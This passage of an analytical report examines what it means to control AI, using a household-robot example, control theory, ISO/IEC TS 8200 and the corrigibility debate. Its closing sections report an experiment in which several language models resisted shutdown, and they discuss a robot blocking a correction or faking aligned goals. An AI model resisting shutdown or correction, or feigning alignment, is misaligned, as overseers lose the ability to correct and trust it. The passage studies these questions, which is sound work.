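China used a definition for the opposite purpose at United Nations talks on autonomous weapons in 2018, when it submitted a paper that characterised lethal autonomous weapons partly by the absence of control. The paper listed five basic characteristics. The weapon is lethal, acts without human intervention or control for its whole task, and cannot be terminated once started. It kills and maims indiscriminately. It also evolves, learning on its own by interacting with its environment and expanding its abilities beyond what people expected.

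A second Chinese paper, in 2022, used the same characteristics to define "unacceptable" autonomous weapons, which it proposed to prohibit. Acceptable weapons could still be highly autonomous, as long as they always remained under human control and people could suspend them at any time.

This approach has an advantage over Yampolskiy's, because it names the dangerous machines and forbids them. But it also depends heavily on a definition, and a strict definition of bad machines leaves too much outside the law, just as a strict definition of good ones does. If a weapon has to show all five characteristics to be unacceptable, a manufacturer can escape the ban by fitting an off switch, even if the weapon learns, selects its own targets and kills indiscriminately. Few armies would want a weapon that they could never turn off, so the ban might prohibit only weapons that nobody was planning to buy.

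Evolution, in the sense of learning from the environment, is close to what Wang means by intelligence. The household robot learns this way whenever it picks up a new dish, and such learning could be welcome there. In the Chinese papers, this feature counts against a weapon only in combination with others, such as lethality and the lack of any way to stop it.

Public appeals about the most advanced AI systems have mostly treated control as a requirement for people to meet. On 30 November 2026, the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, called on nations to agree that humans must always keep control of AI. His office announced, in "We need to draw a line in the sand", that Britain would use its 2027 presidency of the G20 group of large economies to seek an agreement covering human oversight, the disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial use. Governments and companies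 could keep or break these promises, and an AI that escaped human control would be evidence that somebody had broken one.

The "Statement on Superintelligence", which the Future of Life Institute published in October 2025, is stricter because it applies before anyone builds the machine. Its signatories, including the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, called for a prohibition on developing superintelligence, to be lifted only with strong public support and a broad scientific consensus that developers could proceed "safely and controllably". The statement treats safety and control as separate requirements, and it uses "superintelligence" for a machine whether or not anyone can control it. If Yampolskiy is right that control is impossible, scientists could never honestly reach the required consensus, and the prohibition would be permanent.

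## The claim that an intelligent system cannot be fully controlled

Yampolskiy claims that advanced AI cannot be fully controlled, partly on the basis of formal impossibility results. Wang made a broader claim in 2012, eight years before the journal debate. He argued that nobody can fully control any intelligent system, even a modest one, because full control would remove the features that make it intelligent. If he is right, Yampolskiy's definition contradicts itself, because it requires a system to be both intelligent and fully controlled.

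Norbert Wiener, the mathematician who founded cybernetics (the study of control and communication in animals and machines), made the claim earlier, in *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (1960). He compared the problem to slavery, since slaveholders want a slave who is clever enough to help but does only what they say. "Complete subservience and complete intelligence do not go together," he wrote, and he supposed that many Greek philosophers enslaved by less intelligent Romans had ended up running their masters' affairs. Bruiger (2018), in *Should Machines Be Tools or Tool-Users?*, argued that a machine is uncontrollable to the extent that it is autonomous. Wang's version is easier to test because he names the things a designer would have to fix.

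### Goals, knowledge and resources

In the *Muehlhauser-Wang Dialogue*, Wang responded to the suggestion that designers could give a machine the right goals before it outgrew their control. He agreed that they could choose any starting goals, but argued that an adaptive system also derives goals from its earlier goals and its beliefs, and that its beliefs come from experience.

Suppose a family tells its household robot to keep the grandfather healthy. The robot learns that he sleeps badly after late visits and starts turning visitors away at eight. Nobody gave it that goal or could have deduced it from the instruction alone. Wang doesn't think such goals are necessarily bad, but he concludes that the designer can't fully control them without also controlling everything the system experiences, which he considers practically impossible.

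Muehlhauser replied that a machine could revise its derived goals and still keep its final ones. Wang argued that even if the goals never changed, the robot's behaviour would still depend on what it knew and on how much time and memory it had. It would treat the grandfather differently if it had read about his medicine, or if it had two seconds to decide instead of two minutes. To settle the behaviour in advance, the designer would have to fix the knowledge and the resources too. Wang granted that this might guarantee safety, but said the result would be an ordinary computer, with no intelligence in his sense.

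The conclusion follows from Wang's definition, which he had been using since 1995. But it only rules out fixing everything about a system, and a designer can fix some parts and leave others open. Wang did this in NARS, which has built-in rules and revisable beliefs. The maker of the household robot could put a stop routine in the fixed part, so that pressing a button always cuts power to the motors. The robot could then learn recipes for ten years without its response to the button changing. It would still be open in Wang's sense, because the button does not limit what people may tell it or ask of it.

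Wang's argument succeeds against Yampolskiy's standard, which requires far more than a reliable stop button. The argument does not refute the more modest demand that people can always make the machine stop.

### Harm through ignorance

Wang also doubted guarantees because even if people agreed on a machine's goals and found a way to enforce them, it could still do damage when it didn't know enough about a new situation.

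For example, an aunt comes to stay and asks the robot for grapefruit juice every morning. She has just started taking a cholesterol drug that grapefruit can make dangerously strong. The robot has never encountered this combination, so it brings the juice. After a week she is ill, even though the robot did exactly as she asked and, in a sense, meant well.

Wang thinks better mathematics would not remove this kind of risk. Whether juice is harmless to a particular aunt is an empirical question, and even strong evidence cannot prove the answer the way a mathematician proves a theorem from axioms.

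This is a good argument against guaranteed safety, but it has less to do with control. The aunt could have stopped the robot at any time, and it would have obeyed, but she had no reason to stop it.

Machines can also do harm in this way without being intelligent. In *The Ethics of Artificial Intelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom and the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky give the example of a toaster, which is designed for bread but may start a fire if somebody puts a cloth in it. A robot that could learn might at least recognize the cloth. A toaster learns nothing and its design never changes, yet it is safe only as long as people use it roughly as the designer expected. Wang's concession that fixing everything might guarantee safety was too generous, because the designer would also have to fix the conditions in which the machine is used.

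### Minai's bounded alignment

Ali Minai, an engineer at the University of Cincinnati, reached a similar conclusion by thinking about animals. *Bounded Alignment* (Minai, 2025) is about alignment, the effort to make AI systems act in line with human norms and preferences. Minai defines general intelligence as an autonomous agent's ability to exploit its environment productively and creatively in almost every situation it meets, including extremely novel ones. He specifies that the agent does this "on its own behalf", not to perform tasks for users.

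He then lists two sets of attributes that people want in such an agent. The safety attributes include obedience, reliability, honesty, transparency and concern for others. The thirteen performance attributes include autonomy, self-motivation, creativity, imagination, the ability to revise plans on the spot, and lifelong learning.

Minai argues that an agent with only the safety attributes would be of little use. Like Russell, he thinks nobody can state an objective completely, and he adds that unforeseen situations keep arising. The agent must therefore work out many of its own subgoals and methods. He thinks even a robot waiter or nursing-home attendant would need all thirteen performance attributes, since otherwise it would keep making bad choices and asking for approval.

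But the same qualities make disobedience possible. An attendant that can imagine how a confused patient sees the room can use that skill to calm her or to deceive the nurse. If it keeps learning for decades, its experience may weaken whatever good behaviour it was built with. Minai concludes that designers must give up some safety for usefulness, and that perfect alignment is impossible even in principle.

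He proposes a lower standard, bounded alignment, named after Simon's bounded rationality. An agent meets this standard if its behaviour is almost always acceptable to almost everyone who deals with it or is affected by it, even if that behaviour is not the best possible. People should expect about as much from it as from a well-behaved person or a trained animal.

That sounds reasonable for one robot, but Minai expects millions or billions of these agents. Suppose ten million robots each make a hundred decisions a day that affect somebody, and one decision in 100,000 is unacceptable. They would make 10,000 unacceptable decisions every day. Most might be as minor as serving cold soup, but the standard measures only how often an agent fails and how many people object, so it ignores whether a failure is that minor or as serious as a house fire.

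The comparison with people is also weaker than it seems. Societies can tolerate the occasional bad person partly because that person cannot copy himself or outthink everyone else. Minai believes artificial agents may be able to do both.

### How much of the conflict comes from the definition

Some of the conflict Minai describes follows from how he defines his terms. If general intelligence means acting on one's own behalf, an assistant that used the same skills only for its employer would lack it, however capable it was. He also writes that an autonomous agent is "by definition, beyond total human monitoring and control". Yampolskiy made control part of the definition of AI, and Minai comes close to making its absence part of the definition of intelligence, but neither definition determines what engineers can build.

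The case of the waiter is a real argument, though, because it is based on what the work requires. But it shows only that a capable robot would be able to disobey, not that it would do so. An accountant who knows enough to detect fraud also knows enough to commit it, and most accountants never do. One agent can combine abilities such as creativity, imagination and quick replanning with dispositions such as honesty and obedience.

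Self-motivation is different, because an agent's own purposes may well conflict with its orders. But it is doubtful that a waiter needs purposes of its own. It has to notice that a table needs clearing and clear it unasked, which takes only a goal derived from serving the restaurant. Minai wants more because animals have drives rooted in self-preservation, and he thinks an agent without them could not succeed in a dangerous world. That is plausible for a fox, which has to stay alive without help, but less so for a waiter that the restaurant can repair or replace.

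Minai's argument is stronger if control means a lifelong guarantee. Nobody can have such a guarantee about an agent that can disobey and whose dispositions may change as it learns. He does allow that designers might build in some immutable features, as long as these reduce performance only slightly and limit or expose misalignment before it becomes dangerous. The household robot's stop routine might be one of them, although he is sceptical about switches in particular.

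### Unforeseen moves in a game that people can stop

A system can be controlled even if nobody can foresee what it will do. The simplest example is a chess program. IBM's computer Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997. Bostrom and Yudkowsky explain that its programmers had to give up predicting its moves, because a program that played only the moves they thought good could not have beaten him. They still had good reason to be confident that its moves would tend towards a win.

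The IBM team could also stop the machine. One of its members sat opposite Kasparov and moved the pieces for the machine, and the team could have resigned any game at any point, whether or not it could foresee the machine's moves.

Prediction is also possible without control, as when astronomers predict an eclipse to the second. Muehlhauser answered Wang with the case of a superintelligent machine whose only final goal is to finish the video game Super Mario Bros within thirty minutes. People could be fairly sure that it would finish without knowing which buttons it would press. The Singularity Institute, which Muehlhauser ran, hoped for guarantees about what an agent is trying to do, given its knowledge, rather than about outcomes. Such a guarantee would be valuable, but people could know a machine's aim without being able to change it.

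Wang could object that Deep Blue learned nothing during a game and was therefore ordinary computation. The checkers programs of the 1950s, which Wiener discussed, are a better example for Wang. These programs reviewed past games and adjusted how much weight they gave to each feature of a position. After ten to twenty hours, they could beat the people who had programmed them, and Wiener concluded that their makers no longer had "completely effective control" over them. The makers could no longer foresee the programs' play or beat them, but they had chosen the features and could still switch the machine off.

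Wiener's stronger argument is that a person can stop a machine before it does harm only if he knows when to stop it. He compared an owner without that knowledge to a patient whose muscles are sound but who cannot stand because he cannot feel where his limbs are. If a factory's program maximizes the output of bottles, the owner may be bankrupt before he learns that he should have stopped it six months earlier, even though he had the switch the whole time.

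In chess, the moves are slow, everyone can see the board, and the worst outcome is a lost game. A program that trades shares thousands of times a second is harder to control, because the money may be gone before anyone can tell a brilliant trade from a ruinous one. Unpredictability weakens control in such cases, but much of the problem comes from speed and poor visibility. An intelligent system that worked slowly and showed people its plans before acting could be easier to stop than a much simpler system that acted fast.

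A chess program also does nothing to protect itself or escape. Minai calls adding kill switches counterproductive and futile, mainly because he expects future agents to be independent and at large in the physical world and cyberspace, rather than confined to data centres under human control. This is a forecast about how companies will build and sell these agents. It doesn't follow from the nature of intelligence, and companies or governments could decide otherwise.

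### Language models with fixed weights

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, raise a different difficulty for Wang. They write software, translate and prove theorems. Training sets a model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine how it responds to a text, and developers usually leave them unchanged while people use the model. If such a model is intelligent, a system can apparently be more than an ordinary computer even when its developer has fixed its knowledge.

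Wang denies that a language model is intelligent. In his original paper, he described the usual form of machine learning as a procedure that turns data into a model, which then serves as an algorithm. In his 2023 essay *Will ChatGPT and its successors be Artificial General Intelligence?*, he added that a language model's primary goal is to speak as people do, whereas an intelligent system would use language to complete a task according to its own needs.

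This saves his claim but raises other problems. *Intelligence is whatever machines cannot (yet) do* (2024) points out that speakers could agree to call GPT unintelligent because it lacks long-term memory or runs on silicon, but they would then be choosing how to use the word. Crosby and Shevlin would have a reason to choose differently, because they wanted success at tasks to count for more. *Natural, Artificial, and Human Intelligences* (2025) attributes the current limitations of chatbots to their lack of a body and apparent lack of awareness, not to frozen weights. Wang's argument also leaves open whether people can fully control language models if those models are not intelligent.

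He could give a better reply, which is that the weights are only part of the system. A model also works from its context, the text it is currently processing. A user can explain the rules of a card game she has just invented, and the model will play it and correct its mistakes when she complains, without any change to its weights. Minai likens the context to working memory and the weights to long-term memory, and he notes that OpenAI gave GPT-4 a way to search its earlier conversations. This kind of stored memory lets a model use what it learned in one conversation in later ones.

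The arrangement resembles NARS, although the fixed core of NARS holds general rules of reasoning, while a language model's weights hold most of what it knows. For Wang, how intelligent a system is depends partly on how efficiently it adapts, so he could say that a model with memory has some intelligence without giving up his definition.

Language models are therefore a weaker counterexample than they first appear, because their behaviour can change even when their weights are fixed. Wang's choice between a fixed computer and an intelligent system also leaves out a system that learns but can be reset. An operator can return a language model to its state at release by deleting its stored memories and starting a new conversation. A household robot built this way could spend ten years learning a family's habits and lose them all in a minute. Its owners might hesitate to reset it, because it would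 also lose the recipes it had learned, and resetting it would not undo anything it had already done.

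## What it means to control a system that keeps learning

A family that can reset its robot but can't remove just one bad habit has some control over it, though under a strict definition that might not count as control. Engineers, philosophers and safety researchers use "control" in different senses, and ten years of learning can end control in one sense but not in another.

### Four ways to follow an order

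Yampolskiy separates four kinds of control by imagining a passenger in a self-driving car who says "Please stop the car!" Under explicit control, the car takes the command almost literally and stops at once, even in the middle of a highway. Under implicit control, it has some common sense and stops at the first safe place, perhaps on the shoulder. Under aligned control, it uses its model of the passenger to infer that he probably needs a toilet, and pulls in at the next rest stop. Under delegated control, it doesn't wait for a command and stops at the gym because it predicts that he could benefit from a workout.

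In 2020, he thought people already had explicit control over assistants such as Siri. In the delegated case, he says the AI is in control, so his list runs from control by a person to control by a machine. He also considers a hybrid in which person and machine merge into a cyborg, but doesn't expect it to last. If the machine part keeps improving and the brain doesn't, the brain becomes a bottleneck, and he expects it to drop out of the partnership in practice.

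The list describes how a car interprets an order, but not what happens when the passenger objects to the interpretation. Suppose the car is heading for the rest stop and he says, "No, now, I'm going to be sick." If it pulls over, he still has the final say, even though the car misinterpreted him at first. If it drives on because it gives more weight to its model of him than to his words, he has lost it. Both cars were under aligned control when he gave the first order, but they differ in corrigibility, the disposition to accept correction. Yampolskiy writes that losing control to AI just means that people are no longer in charge. By that test, whether the car accepts the correction matters more than how it interpreted the first order.

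A machine that learns can also move along this list without anyone deciding that it should. In its first week, the household robot may let go of a pan of hot oil if someone shouts "Stop cooking!" By the third year, it turns off the gas first. By the tenth, it has learned that the grandmother shouts this whenever she smells garlic, so it opens a window and keeps cooking. Each change probably looked like an improvement at the time, but the grandmother may have wanted the robot to stop.

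### Steering from any state to any other

In control theory, the branch of engineering and mathematics that studies how to steer systems such as aircraft and chemical plants, a system is controllable if suitable inputs can bring it from any state to any other in finite time. A system's state is a set of numbers that describes it completely at one moment, so anyone who knows the state and all later inputs can work out the system's future without knowing its past.

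A very simple model of the household robot shows how this works. Its state consists of two numbers. One is the dinner time, in hours after six o'clock, and the other is the strength of the owner's standing request for a later dinner. Each day the owner can raise or lower the request by speaking to the robot. Dinner then moves by the strength of the request multiplied by *c*, a number that measures how much influence the robot gives to requests. In symbols:

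x(k+1) = A x(k) + B u(k)

Here x(k) is the state on day k, made up of the dinner time and the request, in that order, and u(k) is the amount that the owner adds to the request that day. The matrix A has the rows (1, c) and (0, 1). Its top row means that tomorrow's dinner time is today's plus c times today's request, and its bottom row means that a request stands until the owner changes it. B is the column (0, 1) because the owner changes the request directly and the dinner time only through the request.

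Engineers use a rank test to check whether such a system is controllable. With two state numbers and one input, they make B and AB the columns of a matrix. B is the direction in which an input pushes the state immediately, and AB is the direction of that push one day later. If these directions lie on different lines, the owner can combine pushes to reach any point in the plane. Otherwise, the owner can only move the state along one line. Here AB is (c, 1), so the matrix has rows (0, c) and (1, 1) and determinant −c. The system is therefore controllable exactly when c is not zero.

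Suppose dinner is at six with no request standing, which is the state (0, 0), and the owner wants it at seven with no request standing, which is (1, 0). After one day the state is (0, u(0)), and after two days it is (c·u(0), u(0) + u(1)). To reach (1, 0), the owner must add 1/c on the first day and subtract it on the second. These inputs have size 1 when *c* is 1, which is like making an ordinary remark and then withdrawing it, but they have size 100 when *c* is 0.01.

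Suppose the robot learns. The owner often changes his mind, so the robot finds that his requests are a poor guide to when the family will sit down, and *c* shrinks year by year. The robot passed the maker's rank test before delivery, and it still passes when *c* is 0.01, although the owner has to insist a hundred times as hard. Once *c* reaches zero, the robot still registers every request, but no request can move dinner from six.

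Real inputs also have limits. If the owner can't change the request by more than 10 in a day, two days are no longer enough when *c* is 0.01. The owner could still do it in seven days by adding 10 on each of the first two, waiting three, and subtracting 10 on each of the last two. Seven days would be fast enough for dinner, but too slow if the robot had started a fire.

Engineers have versions of the rank test for systems that change over time, but to use them they must know how the system will change. How a learning robot will change depends on experience it hasn't had yet. One response is to use adaptive controllers, which re-estimate a changing system while they steer it.

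Controllability is in some ways more than a family needs, since it means being able to bring a robot into every possible state, including dangerous ones. Engineers often accept a weaker property, stabilizability, which requires only that whatever people can't steer settles down by itself.

In other ways controllability is too little, because being able to reach a state doesn't mean being able to stay there. In the example with *c* equal to 1, an owner who forgets to withdraw his request gets dinner at seven, then at eight, then at nine. Controllability also doesn't guarantee a good route. An aircraft that could gain height only by diving first might still pass the rank test. Like controllability, Yampolskiy's full control requires that people be able to set every relevant aspect of the system, but he also wants the settings to hold against hackers and careless users.

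### Enough responses for every disturbance

The rank test assumes that the owner can choose any input. W. Ross Ashby, a British psychiatrist and pioneer of cybernetics, studied how many different responses a controller needs. In *An Introduction to Cybernetics* (1956), he used "variety" to mean either the number of distinct elements in a set or the base-2 logarithm of that number, which measures variety in bits.

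Suppose that every morning the robot sets the heating too high by some whole number of degrees from 0 to 8. The owner has a remote control with three buttons, which lower the temperature by 0, 3 or 6 degrees. If he always picks the best button, the house ends up 0, 1 or 2 degrees too warm. No strategy could reduce these three outcomes to two. Each button turns different errors into different temperatures, so at most three of the nine errors, one per button, can lead to the same temperature. The nine errors must therefore lead to at least three temperatures. To get the temperature exactly right every morning, the owner would need nine buttons.

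This is Ashby's law of requisite variety, which he summed up as "only variety can destroy variety". *The Law of Requisite Variety*, an article on the cybernetics site Principia Cybernetica, gives a version that allows for buffering, meaning anything that absorbs disturbances passively, as thick walls do in a house:

V(E) ≥ V(D) − V(R) − K

V(E) is the variety of outcomes, V(D) the variety of disturbances, V(R) the variety of the controller's responses, and K the reduction due to buffering, all in bits. The heating example has no buffering, so K is zero. The nine errors amount to about 3.2 bits and the three buttons to about 1.6, which leaves 1.6 bits, or three outcomes.

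Learning tends to increase the variety the owner must deal with. If the robot learns that it can also leave the windows shut, half open or fully open, there are 27 combinations of window and temperature. With the same three buttons, the owner can now only narrow these to nine outcomes, although the remote control works as well as it did on delivery.

People can sometimes control a machine that can do more things than they can. Ashby's law assumes that a given response turns different disturbances into different outcomes, and a stop button breaks that condition, because cutting the robot's power ends its meddling whichever of the 27 combinations it has chosen. *The Status of Requisite Variety* (Dewhurst, 1991) argues that the law is a limited tautology, not a generally applicable law, and that people who treat it as an empirical truth may miss options when they design controllers. The stop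 button is one such option.

If the owner stops the robot, the family has to manage the heating itself. An owner who wants the robot's help, and not just protection from it, needs finer responses than stopping it. He could get them from another machine, such as a thermostat that corrects the robot's errors one by one, but then he would depend on the thermostat.

### Setting goals and reaching them

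Chin and colleagues define control as setting plausibly attainable goals and reliably achieving them, whereas this report has so far treated it as something a person has over a machine. They add that the outcome must not be a foregone conclusion, so nobody controls the sunrise. A lottery winner didn't control the result either, because nobody can win a lottery reliably.

They call whoever sets a goal an entity, and whatever the entity uses to reach that goal a system. The two can overlap. For example, a teacher who wants a class to learn algebra is also part of the system that teaches the class. An AI can count as an entity if it behaves in a sufficiently goal-directed way, whether or not it is conscious. The household robot may therefore be both part of the family's system and an entity itself, much like a driver who works for a delivery company. The company doesn't steer the van, but it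 gets its parcels delivered by setting routes and limits and perhaps offering a bonus.

Chin and colleagues list four things that an entity needs in order to be in control:

- It has to be able to set goals and change them later. A family that has forgotten how to cook may find that it can no longer choose to do without the robot.
- It needs a working control loop of sensing, deciding and intervening. Parents who are out from eight to six sense very little of what the robot does at home, however good their stop button is.
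- It needs requisite variety, and what matters is how much its system will actually use. A heater that could warm the house in a blizzard doesn't help if its settings never allow full power.
- The goals of the parts have to fit the goals of the whole where they meet. A driver who plays the guitar after work does the delivery company no harm.

The last two often conflict, because rules that keep a system aligned tend to reduce the variety of what it will do. Suppose the maker forbids the robot to lift people. That prevents accidents, but it also means the robot can't lift the grandfather if he falls in the bath when no one else is home. Chin and colleagues add that an entity's goals may shift when its variety grows, because things that once seemed impossible become possible. If so, the family may need to check the robot's goals again after it learns new skills, even if those goals fitted perfectly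 on the day of delivery.

They also argue that no entity can have absolute control, because nobody can be certain of reaching a goal, any control loop can fail, no system has a response to everything that might happen, and whoever delegates work gives up some power to those who do it. Their conclusion applies to governments, companies and shepherds as well as the owners of AI. But a shepherd with a good dog can still be in control of the flock without directing every sheep. Likewise, a family could be in control of when it eats without controlling how the robot plans its shopping.

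This argument alone is not enough to reject Yampolskiy's standard. He calls a tic-tac-toe program fully controllable because people can verify its source code line by line. That claim is about the program, so a power cut during the game wouldn't refute it. He could agree that nobody has absolute control over the world and still ask for a guarantee about the machine.

The definition also depends heavily on "plausibly" and "reliably", whose meaning Chin and colleagues leave to the context and to whoever sets the goal. They count replacing worthwhile goals with worse ones as a way of losing control. Still, a family could spend ten years gradually giving up every wish that the robot didn't satisfy. By its own standards, the family would then be in control, because it would get everything it still wanted.

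### Reasons and responsibility

Another sense of control comes from the debate over autonomous weapons, where the British organisation Article 36 began calling for "meaningful human control" in 2013. Many governments and campaigners took up the phrase, but few agreed on what it meant. The philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven tried to make it precise in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (2018). They drew on a theory of moral responsibility in which people control their actions if they act from their own capacity to respond to reasons.

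They set two conditions. Under the tracking condition, the system must respond to the relevant moral reasons of the people who design and use it, and to the relevant facts of its surroundings. Under the tracing condition, at least one person involved in designing or operating the system must understand what it can do, its possible effects, and that others may rightly hold him or her responsible for those effects.

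Meaningful human control doesn't require anyone to steer the system. An automatic barrier at a railway crossing may be under such control with nobody present, because it responds to the relevant facts and engineers take responsibility for it. A soldier who fires whenever a green light comes on, without knowing what the light means, operates the weapon but has no meaningful control over it.

The household robot has trouble with both conditions. When it started turning the grandfather's visitors away at eight, it responded to one of the family's reasons, his sleep, but not to another, his enjoyment of company. The family can correct this failure of tracking once they notice it. Tracing is harder to restore because the relevant knowledge is split between the maker's engineers, who know the learning rule but have never met the grandfather, and the family, who know him and the robot's habits but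 not how it formed them. After ten years there may be no single person who understands enough to answer for what the robot does next.

In 2004, the philosopher Andreas Matthias argued that the maker of a learning machine may be unable to predict what it will do and so can't fairly take the blame. He called this problem the "responsibility gap." A company could narrow the gap by sending someone once a year to review what each robot has learned, but it would have to pay for the visits, and the reviewer would need some way to read what the robot had learned.

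### A technical standard for intervention

Companies that sell AI systems need criteria they can test. To meet this need, the International Organization for Standardization and the International Electrotechnical Commission published technical specification TS 8200, *Controllability of automated artificial intelligence systems* (2024). It uses "controllability" to mean the property of an AI system that lets a controller intervene in its functioning. The system must show its state well enough for the controller to act on it, and must accept and carry out instructions that change that state.

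This kind of controllability is much weaker than the kind in control theory, which requires that the controller be able to bring the system into every state. A household robot with a status light and a reliable stop button could count as controllable for the purpose of stopping it.

The dinner example shows why the two conditions aren't enough. When *c* is zero, the robot accepts the owner's request, which changes its state because the request is part of that state, but dinner doesn't move. ISO/IEC covers this case by treating control as effective only if it works as intended, has acceptable side effects and is applied through the right control points. These are the switches or functions where a controller can act on the system. ISO/IEC also defines an out-of-control state as an unsafe state in which the system can't receive or execute feasible instructions. Its listed causes include broken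 communications and a lack of resources, so a robot with no signal could be out of control without having learned anything.

Learning creates a different problem for this approach, which relies on engineers identifying a system's states during design. Each state should last long enough to test, and qualified people should be able to observe it. But ISO/IEC acknowledges that nobody can fully determine in advance what a deep-learning model may output, so unidentified states can always exist. It also counts uncertain states as unsafe. Together, these statements imply that engineers can never list all the safe and unsafe states of such a system.

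ISO/IEC says that controllability can be important for systems whose methods don't allow people to explain or verify them fully. It doesn't conclude that such systems are uncontrollable. This is sensible, because people most need a way to intervene when they can't predict what a machine will do. But it doesn't resolve the difficulty Wiener raised with his bottle factory, that a controller who can't recognise a bad state won't know when to intervene.

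### Who the controller is

ISO/IEC defines a controller as an authorised human or another external agent, and deliberately leaves open who or what that is. At least three parties could be the household robot's controller. The maker can change its software, the family gives it orders and teaches it, and the public sets rules for it through legislatures and courts.

Suppose the family wants the robot to let the neighbour in, but the maker sends an update that bars visitors without a registered photograph. When the neighbour rings the bell, the robot keeps the door shut, so the maker, rather than the family, controls it. A city ordinance also requires every household robot to open the door to firefighters, which means a firefighter would get in whatever the family or the maker preferred. The family, the maker and the city can't all have the final say over the door, because they can give conflicting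 orders about it.

Anyone who makes full control a condition for being AI therefore has to name the controller. Otherwise the same robot could count as AI for the maker but not for the family. Yampolskiy names humanity when he states the control problem, but humanity as a whole cannot answer the robot's questions at the door, so in practice someone has to act for it. Chin and colleagues avoid the problem by always asking who is in control and at what level, so the family, the maker and the public could each be in control of different goals.

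Learning shifts the balance of control among the maker, the family and the public. On the day of delivery, the maker knows the robot best, and one inspection can cover ten million identical robots. Ten years later, the robots all differ because each has learned habits from its household, and the family may predict its robot's behavior better than the maker can. Control is harder for the public, because its control loop runs through accident reports, new laws and product recalls, and a single rule has to suit all ten million robots. A rule requiring a working stop button is easier to enforce across such varied robots than one about how they should treat visitors.

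A handover can also go wrong. ISO/IEC describes the transfer of control as a process in which one controller releases a set of control points and another takes them over, and warns that both may be uncertain. If the family believes the maker is watching the robot remotely, but the maker closed its monitoring service last year, each may assume the other will step in.

### Three systems compared

The table applies these senses to three systems. The chess program has fixed code, learns nothing, and lets its user set up any position or end the game. The language model has fixed weights and stored memories that its operator can delete. The household robot, now in its tenth year, has a working stop button and a status light, but its owners can't remove a single habit. Different details would change the answers; for example, a robot that ignored its stop button would do worse in several rows.

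| Sense of "controlled" | Fixed chess program | Language model | Household robot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explicit control: it follows the literal order | Yes, for the few commands it has | Mostly, though it may refuse or misread an order | Yes for "stop", no for "forget his face" |
| Implicit control: it follows the order sensibly | No, it has no common sense to apply | Often | Often, and better than when it was new |
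| Aligned control: it does what the person probably hopes for | No, it has no model of the person's wishes | Partly, since it guesses and can guess wrong | Partly, since it knows the family but misjudged the grandfather |
| Delegated control: it decides for the person | Only over its own moves | Only if people let it act without orders | Yes, when it acts unasked, but then the robot is in control |
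| Control theory: inputs can bring it to any state | Yes, for the position on the board | Yes, for its current text and memories, but not its weights | Unknown, because nobody has a current model of it |
| Requisite variety: people have enough responses | Enough to end the game, rarely enough to win it | Enough to end a conversation, not to correct every answer | Enough to stop it, not to correct every habit |
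| Being in control: people set goals and reliably reach them | Yes for a practice game, no for beating it | Yes for a first draft, no for a faultless one | Yes for dinner, less so for the grandfather's well-being |
| Meaningful human control: tracking and tracing | Yes, since little is at stake and its programmers understand it | Partly, since it responds to many reasons but few people can answer for a given reply | Doubtful, since no one person may understand both the learning rule and the family |
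| ISO/IEC controllability: a controller can see its state and intervene | Yes | Yes for stopping it, though some of its states remain unidentified | Yes for stopping it, while the button and light work |

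## Control through the initial design

A robot's maker has the most influence over it before delivery. Yampolskiy divides the available methods into capability control and motivational control. Capability control limits what a machine can do, for example by confining it or adding a shut-off mechanism, and he reports general agreement that this works only for a while. In motivational control, designers try to give the machine harmless aims. He also quotes a view that designers should make a robot friendly from the start while recognising that their design may be flawed and that the robot will keep learning. Goals chosen before delivery may not be able to govern a machine after ten years of learning.

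### Starting goals and derived goals

In the 2012 *Muehlhauser-Wang Dialogue*, Wang agreed with Muehlhauser that starting goals matter but denied that they would always dominate a system's decisions. He argued that two systems with the same design and starting goals could end up with very different goals if their experiences differed, and that the goals one system derives can conflict with each other.

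The robot that turned away late visitors so that the grandfather would sleep shows how a derived goal might outweigh the original one. Suppose the quiet evenings helped in the first winter, and the robot then arranged the door, the telephone and the dinner time around them. By the fifth year the grandfather is lonely and his health is declining. With unlimited time, the robot would check every goal against its original instruction and stop turning visitors away. If its time is limited, it may rarely check, and dozens of its habits now depend on having no visitors at eight.

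Muehlhauser expected advanced systems to protect their final goals, which they pursue as ends in themselves, even as their derived goals changed. This tendency is called goal preservation. He quoted Bostrom's explanation that an agent is more likely to achieve its present final goals if it still has them later, so it has a reason now to stop anyone from changing them. For example, a robot whose only final goal was the grandfather's health would resist an update that made it care only about clean floors, because his health would suffer afterwards.

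Wang and Muehlhauser partly had different machines in mind. Wang complained that most of Muehlhauser's conclusions were about systems like AIXI, a mathematical model of an ideal agent with unlimited computing power, which is not intelligent by Wang's definition. To preserve its final goals, an agent has to keep them separate from its derived goals, foresee what a change would do, and notice the change in time. A finite system may fail at any of these. People often do, which is how someone with no interest in money at twenty may come to care a great deal about it by forty without having decided to.

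Even if Muehlhauser is right, goal preservation helps only when the first goals were right. Suppose the maker defined the grandfather's health as low blood pressure, and the robot learns that it can keep his blood pressure low by keeping him in bed. The family complains and the maker prepares a correction. The correction would serve the robot's current goal less well, so the robot has a reason to block it. *Corrigibility* (Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues, 2015) points out that a machine would have this reason even if it understood that its programmers meant something else. The machine might also gain by pretending to share the intended goal until nobody could correct it.

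Researchers disagree about how many real machines would behave like this. Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, argues that an agent may have several final goals, including respect for what people want, and that staying switched on could serve one goal and harm another. The argument therefore needs premises about which goals the agent has and how it weighs them. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) criticises a mathematical version of the argument, which claims that most rearrangements of an agent's values would favour avoiding shutdown. A person who values helping an old lady at 1 and robbing her at −100 would become a robber if the two numbers were swapped, but it doesn't follow that this person could easily have been a robber. Training doesn't shuffle values at random either. This is a good reply to claims about nearly all possible agents, but it is less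 reassuring about the blood-pressure robot, because imperfect training might produce a slightly wrong goal.

Thorstad also reviews an experiment in which Schlatter and colleagues gave thirteen language models a list of mathematics problems. Partway through, the models were notified that requesting the next problem would trigger a shutdown. OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4 resisted shutdown in 88% to 95% of runs. An instruction to comply with shutdown requests reduced the rate to 2% for o3 and 0% for GPT-5, but only to 72% for Grok 4. Researchers at Google DeepMind later eliminated the behaviour in three models by telling them how to let the shutdown happen. The models had been instructed to finish a task, so the results may reflect confusion about which instruction took priority more than any drive to survive.

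### Which agents would change their own goals

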